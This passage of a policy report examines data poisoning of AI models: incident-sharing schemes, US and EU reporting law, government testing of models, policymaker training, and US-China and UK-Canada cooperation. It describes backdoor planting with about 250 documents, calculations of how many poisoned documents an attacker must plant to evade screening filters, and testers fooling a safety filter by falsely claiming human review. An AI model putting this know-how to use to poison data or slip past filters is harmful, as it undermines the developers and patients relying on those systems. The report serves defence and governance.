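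In 2024 MITRE added a scheme for sharing AI incidents, in which companies submit reports and receive anonymised ones from other members. HCA Healthcare, a large American hospital company, was among the first participants. The hospitals in the triage case need something close to this, so that one of them could learn that others had seen the same phrase. The scheme would help them only if the phrase stayed in the reports after they were anonymised.

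Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025, its members agreed to share information on weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides about the Forum's work from the workshop in May, lists data poisoning as one of its two examples of a weakness. Members can compare suspicious websites before a training run, which is the best time to act. However, the public can't see what they share, and a dataset's curator would hear about a problem only if a member chose to pass it on.

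The Forum plays no part in incident reporting, in which a law requires a company to notify an authority. California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Once the delayed duties in the EU's AI Act begin, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents such as a death, though medical devices will mostly keep their own reporting rules. These duties begin after harm has happened, so an engineer who found the planted documents before anyone was hurt would probably not have to report them.

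### What holds companies back

A written report that a product may be poisoned can become evidence in court. Musser and colleagues found that American courts had decided almost no cybersecurity cases on their merits, partly because plaintiffs struggle to show that they have the right to sue, so companies can't easily predict what an admission will cost. Musser and colleagues also suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could accuse a developer of deception if it advertised a model as robust when it had foreseeable weaknesses. That threat should discourage false advertising, but it could also discourage a company from investigating its own models too closely.

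Lawyers often deal with this by directing the investigation themselves, so that its findings remain confidential. An October 2026 National Law Review article on federal incident advice recommends this where appropriate. This is sensible for the company, but a report written to be kept out of court is difficult to share with the dataset's other users.

Competition law is a smaller obstacle, because companies can exchange a list of bad web domains without discussing prices or plans. A joint decision to stop using one commercial data supplier is riskier, since the supplier might call it a boycott, or sue for defamation if the suspicion proved wrong. CISA's *Preliminary Considerations of Paths to Enable Improved Multi-Directional Sharing of SCRI* (2025), produced by a working group of officials and companies on technology supply chain risks, concludes that government and industry need to share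 threat information in all directions. For poisoning, that includes naming suppliers, which is riskier than passing on a sample of malicious code.

Concerns about reputation and secrecy also discourage reporting. Developers treat the contents of their training data as a trade secret, and confirming that a model was trained on a certain site may invite a copyright claim from the site's owner. A curator who admits to distributing poisoned files may lose users to a rival who never checked for them.

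The main American protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It shields companies that share "cyber threat indicators" under its rules from lawsuits over the sharing, exempts the sharing from antitrust law, and bars the government from releasing what they send under freedom-of-information requests. Companies must first remove personal details unrelated to the threat. The Act defines a threat as an action on or through an information system that could harm the security of a system or its data and that the First Amendment doesn't protect. Breaking into the hospital's server to alter a guideline plainly fits this definition. Publishing a false health page on one's own website may not, because it might count as protected speech. This uncertainty supports Banerjee and Aarne's call for explicit protection for reports of poisoning.

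The protection can also lapse. Congress let the Act expire on 30 September 2025 and revived it that November, at first for less than three months, so a company has to check that it is in force before relying on it. The government channel built under the Act sends everyone a single feed without enough context to show what is relevant, according to an inspector general's review that a law firm summarised in Wiley Connect's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain*. A warning about one medical dataset would be of little use to the triage firm if it arrived among thousands of unrelated alerts. Many agencies also can't move information between classified and ordinary networks.

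In July 2026, CISA also set up ANCHOR-CI, a framework of councils where the government and infrastructure operators can exchange information. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, reports that it will initially run for two years. Hospitals are critical infrastructure, so their representatives could raise AI supply chain risks there, though councils are better suited to discussing general risks than to sharing urgent warnings.

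The Forum warns in its slides against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. This advice benefits large developers by keeping some of their exchanges away from regulators, but it is sound for early suspicions, which companies would otherwise keep to themselves until they were certain. US aviation offers a possible compromise. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential NASA programme can usually avoid a penalty, though the programme doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could protect curators who quickly report a poisoned file, but not those who hide one.

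Buyers can also require notice by contract. Participants in NIST's May workshop wanted clauses on notification, audit rights and the preservation of evidence, because vendors often hold the records that investigators need. Late warnings are another reason for such clauses. TechRadar's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that OpenAI told Australia about a breach by one of its agents 84 days after it happened. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so a warning that late could leave them less than a week to examine the evidence. The incident didn't involve poisoning, but a hospital investigating a poisoning attack would face the same problem.

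### The American incident practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. CAISSI, NIST's AI testing centre, did NIST's part of the work. ExecutiveGov reports that companies and others in a NIST consortium gave feedback on the text. The practices include preserving model files and logs, notifying anyone whose systems an agent compromised, and sharing lessons with CAISSI and the NSA. A developer that followed them would keep much of the evidence needed to investigate a backdoor.

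But the practices define a "control incident" by an agent's *uninstructed* actions, and they count actions caused by an intentionally backdoored model as instructed. If a poisoned agent deleted a customer's files, the developer might have to report an ordinary cyberattack, but the event would not count as a control incident, and the requests for voluntary reports would not cover it. The developer might not know which rules applied until it had found the cause.

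### Tests by government institutes

Musser and colleagues wanted governments to go beyond writing standards and provide places to test models or enable outside audits. The UK and the US have since done a good deal of this. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, several companies promised to let governments test their models. In August 2024, the American institute that later became CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that allowed it to examine major new models before and after release.

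The British and American institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. They compared the models with earlier ones on biology, hacking and software development. They also examined how well Claude's safeguards resisted attempts to get around them, but they weren't looking for poisoned data.

Some of the later work led to repairs. In 2025 the American testers found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other sites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI reported fixing the flaws within one business day. Testers at Anthropic found that they could fool an early version of a safety filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. They also found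 a more general way around its safeguards, which led the company to restructure them.

These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to publish, but they are still good evidence that outside testers find problems that skilled internal teams have missed. The repairs were quick partly because the flaws were in software and filters around the models. A backdoor in the parameters of either company's model might have taken months to remove.

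Testing for poisoning also needs more access. An institute that can only send prompts to a model is unlikely to find an unknown trigger. With the model's files, it could use scanners such as Microsoft's, and with the training records it could check for suspect sources. Companies guard both closely. A June 2026 executive order calls for a system for AI companies to submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, Gold reports. That is enough time for many tests of what a model can do, but not for an audit of trillions of tokens of training data.

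Governments have worked with outsiders on poisoning itself. Examples include the 250-document study by Anthropic and two British institutes, and the TrojAI contest, whose test rounds still appeared in NIST (2026) workshop slides on the agency's AI security work. The institutes have been right not to certify commercial models as free of backdoors, since no test can yet show that a model has none.

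### The international network's joint exercises

In November 2024, AI institutes and similar bodies from nine countries and the European Union formed what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run the same tests on the same models, partly to find out whether institutes in different countries get the same results.

In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and the tendency to invent facts not in a supplied text. Seemingly small differences in method affected the scores. Two institutes might therefore reach different conclusions about the same model's safety merely because they worded the instructions differently.

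Singapore led the second exercise, which tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Both native speakers and an automated grader checked the answers. The safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, and the automated grading still needed human supervision. In the third exercise, in 2025, the members tested AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Britain led the part on hacking, which also examined how much settings such as the number of attempts changed an agent's score.

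None of the three exercises set out to detect poisoned training data or a planted backdoor. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* calls for shared tests for poisoning and suggests that the network could help align methods. This work would suit the network, because the exercises have already shown how easily results vary, and a false accusation of poisoning could ruin a developer.

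A joint test could borrow TrojAI's method, with some institutes planting backdoors and others searching for them. Sharing the work would help because a convincing test needs many models. Suppose the members want 95% confidence that a scanner finds at least nine in ten of the backdoors they plant. If its true rate were exactly 90%, the chance that it would find 29 in a row is:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

A scanner that caught all 29 of 29 poisoned models would therefore just pass, and a single miss would mean testing more. Ten members could supply the models by poisoning three each. Microsoft's scanner, which found 36 of 41, would not have passed. The members would also need clean models to measure false alarms, and a pass would apply only to the kinds of trigger they had planted.

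Smaller institutes could afford to use fine-tuned models, but these would not test whether a scanner can find backdoors from pre-training, like the one in the triage assistant. For that, a few members with more computing power could train small models from scratch on poisoned text and lend them to the other members. The network could publish most of the models after the exercise to help outside researchers, and keep the rest hidden for later tests, as TrojAI did.

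## What policymakers need to know and how they are taught

Even if the international network ran its joint test and a scanner caught all 29 planted backdoors, a health minister would still have to decide whether hospitals can keep using a triage assistant. She would need to know that the result covers only the kinds of trigger the testers thought of. Hershkovitz argues that officials often lack this sort of understanding, and that engineers are partly to blame.

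### Assurance and error rates

By his account, national security officials talk about assurance, deterrence and "decision advantage", while engineers talk about optimisation, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and statistical performance. The two groups can understand the same sentence differently. If an engineer reports that the triage assistant rated 96% of test cases correctly, an official may hear that the product is safe, when the engineer means only that it got 4% of one collection of past cases wrong. The score doesn't show whether the assistant has a backdoor, since the test cases are unlikely to contain its trigger.

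Hershkovitz warns that decision-makers who treat a model's output as authoritative rather than probable may act with misplaced confidence. He relies mostly on other policy papers and the history of earlier technologies, so his account doesn't establish how common the problem is.

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) compared the definitions of AI in policy documents with those that AI researchers preferred in two surveys, of 98 and 86 people. The researchers favoured definitions based on what a system technically does, while the policy documents tended to compare systems with human thinking or behaviour. A rule based on the human comparison might miss a triage program, which easily fits a technical definition but doesn't much resemble a person. The surveys predate ChatGPT, and the difference may have narrowed since.

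### What officials say they know

YouGov polled 108 British MPs in May 2023, and 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society, according to Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 30%. Only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate AI, according to Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do*.

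Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, towns and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Of these, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, 30% felt adequately informed, and 57% thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. That expectation may do more harm than the lack of knowledge, because a county board that approves a public hospital's software contract may be making a decision about AI even if nobody at the meeting mentions it.

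Newer polls mostly measure use. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff by Penta Group, a consultancy, in which 27% said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports a poll answered by 40 state legislators. Most used AI in their work, but 38% were undecided about whether government should use it more. That sample is small, and legislators interested in AI may have been more likely to answer. Using a chatbot doesn't teach officials how it can go wrong. It also exposes them to poisoning, because a chatbot that retrieves a planted page for the public will retrieve it for them too.

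Hale, in *Tech workers aren't sure MPs understand what AI actually does*, reports a poll in which 64% of British technology workers called the public debate about AI poorly informed. The poll measured workers' opinions of that debate, so it is weak evidence of what MPs know.

All these figures record what people think of themselves or of others. No published result from these polls comes from a factual question about how AI fails, let alone one about poisoning. Better evidence is hard to collect. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of American state policy, analysed committee reports and did without interviews because state officials are difficult to recruit. Zambia's National Assembly had an easier time as an employer. It surveyed all its members and staff before planning any training, and an IPU account of the exercise describes uneven knowledge and significant gaps in awareness of AI governance.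 (The IPU is the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide organisation of national parliaments.)

South Africa's draft national AI policy became an unplanned test of how reviewers behave. In April 2026 the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft after journalists found that an AI system had invented at least six of its 67 references. Pinto (2026) points out in *MPs cannot meet overseeing duty if they are unaware of AI infrastructure* that the cabinet had already approved the draft and nobody who reviewed it had noticed the invented references. No attacker was involved. A reviewer who looked up ten references at random would have had a 64% chance of picking at least one of the six, and looking up all 67 would have taken a few hours.

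### Four questions

The IPU defines AI literacy as the ability to understand, critically evaluate and effectively interact with AI. That definition is too broad to teach from. Pinto, an attorney who trains South African MPs, instead wants members to ask what problem a system is meant to solve, what information it relies on, whether people can challenge its decisions, and who is responsible for mistakes.

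Her questions are good for most systems, but a supplier could answer all of them well even if its product had a backdoor. The table gives four questions more specific to poisoning, with replies the triage supplier might give a health official.

| Question | A useful reply | A reply to challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the data come from? | A dated list of sources, and a plain admission of what the supplier doesn't know about the base model | "Publicly available data" |
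| Who can change them? | The people who can edit labels, guidelines and model files, with a log of changes; for web text, possibly anyone | "Our servers are secure" |
| What can your tests rule out, and what can't they? | The attacks that the testers tried, how many they caught, and the kinds they left out | "The model passed every test" |
| Whom will you tell if something is wrong? | Named contacts at each hospital and at the base model's developer, with a deadline | "We take security very seriously" |

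The replies in the last column may all be true without ruling out planted data. Officials need to notice when a supplier has answered an easier question than the one they asked, but they don't need to know how to train a model.

### A briefing about a billion documents

Suppose a developer tells a parliamentary committee that it screened 99.9% of its one billion documents. The remaining 0.1% is one million documents, which is 4,000 times the 250 that were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The percentage alone would therefore give the committee little assurance.

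The possibility of an attack isn't evidence that the model has been poisoned. Policymakers also can't assume that 250 poisoned documents would be enough to compromise it, since nobody has tested that number on the largest models or for every kind of attack.

A third conclusion is more tempting, that the developer should hurry up and screen the last million. Whether this would help depends on why the software skipped them. If it skipped documents at random, because of crashes for instance, then only one planted document in 1,000 would escape screening. But planted documents also get through when the software reads them and notices nothing. If it catches a share *c* of the poisoned documents it reads, the share that gets through is

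0.001 + 0.999 × (1 − *c*)

and an attacker who needs 250 documents in the training set must plant 250 divided by that figure.

| Share of poisoned documents the filter catches | Documents to plant if it screens 99.9% | Documents to plant if it screens everything |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 250,000 | No number is enough |
| 99% | about 22,700 | 25,000 |
| 90% | about 2,480 | 2,500 |
| 6% | about 266 | about 266 |

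The last row uses the best result any filter achieved in the main tests by Draganov and colleagues. Those tests involved a different kind of attack, on fine-tuning data, so the row is a pessimistic illustration, not a forecast. Even if the filter caught 90% of poisoned documents, screening the last million documents would force the attacker to plant only about 20 more. The share of documents screened, which the developer puts at 99.9%, is therefore the part of the process that matters least.

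The answer changes if the software skipped documents for a reason, such as a language it couldn't read or files over a certain length. An attacker who learned the reason could make all 250 documents the kind that the software skips. So the committee should ask which documents the software skipped and why. It should also ask how many poisoned documents the software caught when the developer's own testers planted some, though the developer can answer this only for attacks that its testers know about. The committee might also ask whether the billion documents include the data for fine-tuning.

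Reading a sample of the training data would be no substitute, because a reader would be very unlikely to come across any of 250 poisoned documents among a billion, whereas checking ten references gave a fair chance of exposing the South African draft because about 9% of its references were false.

### Courses, fellowships and exercises

Most teaching for legislators is short. Pinto opens her sessions by asking MPs whether they use AI. Most say no, because they think of AI as ChatGPT and forget their spam filter. She reports that they start asking better questions within hours. She wants the South African parliament to add the subject to its induction for new members and its existing budget workshops. In the United States, Stanford University has run a roughly three-day boot camp for congressional staff since 2022. In October 2026, the UN Development Programme published *Parliaments and Artificial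 Intelligence*, a guidance note on the support parliaments ask for.

Civil servants who buy software are arguably a better audience than legislators, since they can put questions into a contract. The American AI Training Act of 2022 requires training for federal employees who work on purchasing. The training must cover how AI works, its benefits and its risks, and the government must update it at least every two years. The law doesn't mention poisoning by name, but its subjects include ways to judge whether a system is reliable and safe.

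In Germany, anyone can take free online courses on the learning platform AI Campus. They include an introduction to AI and a course on the basics of the EU's AI Act, and the federal research ministry funds the platform's related project with universities, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026). Such courses can reach people who would not be invited to a boot camp, such as town clerks, but they have to be general and may cover data poisoning only briefly or not at all.

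Fellowships put technical experts in policymakers' offices instead of teaching the policymakers themselves. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, usually for a year, and newer schemes do the same for technologists. Unlike a course, a fellowship gives an office someone who can read a supplier's reply on the day it arrives. But when the fellow leaves, the office may lose the only person with the technical knowledge to do this.

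Exercises let participants practice making decisions. In June 2024, CISA held a four-hour exercise on an AI security incident with more than 50 experts from government and industry at a Microsoft office in Virginia. The published summary gave few details of the simulated incident, so it is unclear whether it involved poisoned data. Hershkovitz wants simulations for decision-makers that test how institutions behave when an AI system's output is plausible but unreliable.

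A half-day exercise would be enough for a health ministry. At nine o'clock, officials learn that three hospitals have reported odd delays. The supplier of the hospitals' AI assistant replies that it is 96% accurate and asks them not to alarm the public. A fourth hospital calls at ten, and a journalist has the story by eleven. The officials must decide whether to tell hospitals to switch the assistant off, without proof and with emergency departments already full. They would probably discover that nobody has a list of the other products built on the same base model. They might never have learned this from a lecture, and the ministry can fix it before a real incident.

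### Article 4 of the AI Act

The EU has put AI literacy into law for people who make or use AI systems, but not for those who regulate them. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has applied to providers and deployers, such as the triage supplier and the hospital. It originally required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff and others who operate the systems for them had a sufficient level of AI literacy. National market surveillance authorities oversee compliance, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. The portal also describes a collection of more than 40 literacy initiatives that the Commission's AI Office has published as examples.

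In November 2025 the Commission proposed to remove the duty from companies and leave governments to encourage AI literacy. The European Parliament refused, and its wording survived almost unchanged, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Since 27 July 2026, providers and deployers have had to take measures to *support the development* of AI literacy, but the article now states that it doesn't require anyone to reach a particular level. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

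Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains that in practice a company should document its training but need not certify each person's competence. This duty is weaker than the old one, since a slide show with an attendance sheet might satisfy it. But the old duty was weaker than it looked, because the law never defined "sufficient". For the hospital, the separate duty to assign competent people to oversee a high-risk system will matter more once it applies, because a nurse who knows when to overrule the assistant protects patients better than a whole staff that has watched the slides.

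A ministry that uses AI is a deployer under the EU AI Act, so Article 4 requires it to support AI literacy among the staff who operate its systems. The article doesn't require ministers or members of parliament to learn about AI before voting on it, and it doesn't mention data poisoning.

### Does the teaching work?

Published evaluations of AI courses for policymakers are hard to find, and the available evidence usually comes from the people who run the courses. Pinto's report that MPs ask better questions within hours is a trainer's impression of her own sessions, with no comparison group or follow-up. The AI Training Act requires the American government to measure participation and collect participants' feedback. Neither measure would show whether a purchasing officer later wrote a better contract.

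Research on other subjects suggests that teaching policymakers about evidence can change policy. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which randomly chosen Brazilian mayors learned about research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Their municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. That is a large effect for so little information, but the policy was cheap, simple and well tested. By analogy, teaching officials to require hashes and dated source records seems more promising than teaching them to judge detection tests, on which researchers disagree.

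A parliament could evaluate its own course at little cost. It could divide 108 members at random into two groups of 54, teach one group in the spring and the other in the autumn, and show everybody the briefing about the billion documents between the two courses. If a quarter of the untaught members and half of the taught ones spotted the briefing's weakness, the difference would almost certainly not be due to chance. Groups of this size would be too small to distinguish a smaller gain, from 25% to 35%, from chance. The parliament should test the members again a year later and check whether their questions in committee had changed.

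### Objections to teaching policymakers

The people with the most money and expertise to teach policymakers often have an interest in what they learn. *Politico* reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI specialists as fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies, received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Critics said the fellows steered Congress towards the distant dangers of AI and rules that would suit leading AI companies. Horizon denied directing its fellows' work. In either case, a senator who relies on a fellow should know who pays the fellow's salary.

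Written material has the same problem. *Why policymakers worldwide must prioritise security for AI*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI website, takes several of its charts from AIShield, a company that sells protection for AI systems, and then recommends security products. It also lists a robot's attempted "escape" and a chatbot's bad advice on eating disorders alongside attacks. As far as anyone knows, both were malfunctions, so readers could confuse failures with sabotage. A course could name its funders on the first slide and have people with no security products to sell choose the syllabus.

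Another objection is that a parliament would do better to hire a few experts than to half-train several hundred politicians. Pinto partly agrees. She compares AI with the budget, which MPs can scrutinise without being accountants because the South African parliament has a budget office to help them. It has no such office for algorithms. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment but stopped funding it in 1995. If a parliament could afford only one of the two, a small permanent staff would be the better choice, because staff can read the documents and remember what the supplier promised last year. But members still decide which hearings to hold and whose advice to follow, so an hour or two on the four questions would help them use that staff.

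Short courses may also leave people overconfident. An official who remembers only "250 documents" might treat it as a universal rule. Claims taught as settled can also change. In *Safeguarding AI*, a primer for policymakers from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, Fatima wrote that models trained on large and diverse datasets "may be less prone to data poisoning". That was a reasonable guess at the time, and she hedged it, but experiments by Souly and colleagues have since produced evidence against it. A policymaker who read only the primer would worry about the wrong models. Teachers could reduce the risk by dating each claim and by asking participants how sure they are of their answers, which would at least expose overconfidence.

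Teaching policymakers about data poisoning won't settle their political disagreements. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans expected broadly similar effects from AI but disagreed much more about what government should do. Two legislators could understand poisoning equally well and still disagree about whether hospitals or taxpayers should pay to prevent it.

### What engineers need to learn

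Hershkovitz holds engineers partly responsible for the gap, because those who ignore the institutions where people use their systems miss what is at stake. An engineer who measures average accuracy may not ask which patients the errors affect, or what a busy nurse will do when she disagrees with the system.

Engineers also need to know some practical law. The engineer at the triage supplier who found the suspicious phrase had to know whom to tell, in what order, and what she was allowed to send them. A computer science degree may teach none of this. When she briefs an official, she should state which decision her result bears on and what would change her mind. "We tried 30 planted triggers and found 27, and we haven't tried any that depend on the meaning of a sentence" is more useful to a minister than "the scanner is 90% accurate".

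## How far international cooperation reaches and what it has changed

The engineer who found the trigger phrase might work in Leeds, the dataset's curator in Brazil, and the base model's developer in California or Hangzhou. A warning or a test result from one country helps the others only if people there understand it and act on it. One can judge how well governments have achieved this by asking whether countries use the same words for the same things, whether a company can meet one country's requirements without starting again for the next, and whether one country accepts an assessment made in another. It also matters whether developers and curators have changed what they do, so that poisoning is harder than it was.

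### Who takes part

Governments discuss AI security in several groups with overlapping members. The United States belongs to most of them, while China participates mainly in the largest.

| Group | Members | Main product on AI security | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, UK, US | Joint guidance and shared intelligence | Voluntary |
| G7 | Seven large democracies, with the EU attending | Code of conduct for developers of advanced AI (2023) | Voluntary |
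| OECD | 38 mostly wealthy countries | AI principles (2019, updated 2024); company reports on the G7 code | Voluntary |
| EU | 27 countries | AI Act | Binding |
| UN | 193 countries, including China | General Assembly resolutions; technical standards through its telecommunications agency | Resolutions do not bind |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, including China's | Formal standards | Voluntary |

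The G7 code asks developers to secure their datasets along with their model weights and servers. The OECD surveys companies on how they follow the code, and about 20 organisations published answers in the first round in 2025. Buyers can compare the answers, but they are self-reported.

*Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, the opinion article on the OECD's website, proposes that the G7 and the OECD's AI partnership lead the joint work on tests and information sharing, starting with France's G7 presidency in 2026. It makes poisoning one of three priorities and calls for research on how developers can recover from suspected poisoning, which most official guidance covers briefly. The OECD is better suited to long projects because it has permanent staff, whereas the G7 has no secretariat and its priorities change with each year's host.

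The UN is the only one of the political groups that includes both China and the United States. In 2024 its General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese-led one on helping poorer countries build their AI skills. Both passed without a vote, partly because they required little of anyone.

### The partnership between Britain and Canada

An agreement between two countries can be more specific than one among 193. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed an AI security partnership that began in May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes three areas of work.

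The governments have promised to work on "interoperable" standards so that companies recognise and widely adopt good security practices, and to choose subjects for later work on common international standards. Interoperable standards need not be identical, but a triage supplier that keeps dated records of its data sources for a British hospital should be able to show the same records to a Canadian one. The promise concerns recognition of practices and doesn't commit a Canadian regulator to accept a British test report.

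The governments will improve how they share information, and sensitive reports can go through Five Eyes channels. Those channels would suit evidence that a foreign state was planting poisoned web pages. But dataset curators can't read reports sent that way, so the reports would help them only if one of the governments also released a public version.

The technical work involves the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. The two governments plan to regularly exchange information on the abilities of advanced models, new risks and testing methods, but will only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

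The announcement mentions neither data security nor poisoning. Both could fit under standards or new risks, but nobody has promised to include them. The Cabinet Office also gives no deadlines or budget and names no standard, so an outsider would struggle to tell in two years whether the partnership had worked. Canada could produce a visible result without waiting for any new text, either by endorsing the joint advice on AI data security, which Britain signed and Canada did not, or by adopting the ETSI standard as a national one.

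### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. Trade officials have experience negotiating with each other, but they don't usually run cybersecurity agencies.

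Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) printed the two governments' nearly identical texts together. In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up the incident channel, but neither text mentions data security or poisoning. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua, doesn't mention them either.

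The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Afterwards, he instead said one of the trip's major achievements was that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue.

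The incident channel is the part most likely to become relevant to poisoning. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several specialists' views on what it might cover. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, gave the example of an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI-driven attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson divided incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI.

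A poisoned dataset fits none of these descriptions well, because it is an attack *on* AI and may do no visible harm for years. Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a shared threshold for notifying each other. If a supplier found several hundred suspicious documents but no injured patients, the incident would probably fall below any threshold the two governments could agree on soon.

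Such a warning could still be in both countries' interest. Developers in both train on English Wikipedia and on text copied from the same websites, so planted pages could end up in American and Chinese models alike. But if an attacker chooses a trigger in one language, or a subject that matters in only one country, the other government has less reason to help. The receiving government might also suspect that the sender had planted the pages itself. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, doubts that either government could easily convince the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not deliberate. Suspicions about poisoning would be even harder to dispel, because a planted page may not show who ordered it.

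### Shared words

Allied governments mostly agree on the basic terms, though their documents differ on whether "poisoning" covers tampering with material that a system looks up after training. China uses the term too, and its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, listed poisoned training data as a risk in its 2024 *AI Safety Governance Framework*.

The Chinese term *anquan* means both safety and security, so one Chinese standard has two English names. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted standard Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* records the same text's adoption on 25 April 2025. An English-speaking engineer who reads "security requirements for training data" will expect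 rules against attackers, while a Chinese official may have offensive or forbidden content in mind, and neither will notice the difference.

The quarrel over what to call the technology is less important, since officials on both sides know they mean the same thing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to use Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The Chinese version of the agreement kept "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) uses the American name for the talks.

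The two governments could open the channel and discover only during an emergency that they mean different things by "incident." Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the word would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

### What China counts as harmful data

Some countries' requirements are more compatible than others. ETSI has mapped its standard to American and Singaporean guidance, and a company can follow all three with much the same records and controls. China's standards for training data are harder to reconcile with these.

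The standard's main text covers the sources of training data, their content, the people who label them, and the model. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a consultancy, describes it as a recommended standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. It carries more weight than "recommended" suggests, because Chinese rules from 2023 require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment before launch, and an earlier technical document with the same title provided the criteria.

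The definition of harmful data comes from China's content rules. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* explains that "illegal and unhealthy information" covers 11 illegal kinds, such as content that opposes the basic principles of the constitution, and 9 undesirable ones, such as exaggerated headlines. A draft in ETO AGORA's archive of AI laws and standards, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, told companies not to collect data from any source in which more than 5% of the material was of these kinds. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the final version keeps the 5% threshold.

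The earlier technical document, ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, also required reviewers to test the whole collection by sampling. They had to read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% of them had to be free of 31 listed risks. If reviewers used software to help them, they had to check at least a tenth of the data, with a pass rate of 98%.

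These thresholds suit material that is common. They do very little against poison, which need not be. A website with a million pages could contain 50,000 forbidden ones and stay within the 5% limit. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor would make up 0.025% of it. In the largest training set of that study, if it contained 260 million documents of ordinary length, the chance that 4,000 random items would include even one of the 250 is about

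4,000 × 250 ÷ 260,000,000 ≈ 0.004

or 0.4%. Finding one wouldn't fail the collection anyway, since the limit allows 160.

| Question | ETSI standard | Chinese requirements |
|---|---|---|
| What makes data harmful? | Someone introduced it with malicious intent | It contains listed content, whoever wrote it and why |
| Is there a numerical limit? | No | 5% for each source; 4% of a manual sample in the earlier document |
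| How would it treat an accurate article that attacks government policy? | As ordinary data | Possibly as harmful |
| How would it treat a planted health page with a hidden trigger? | As poisoning | As harmful if reviewers notice that its content matches a listed risk |
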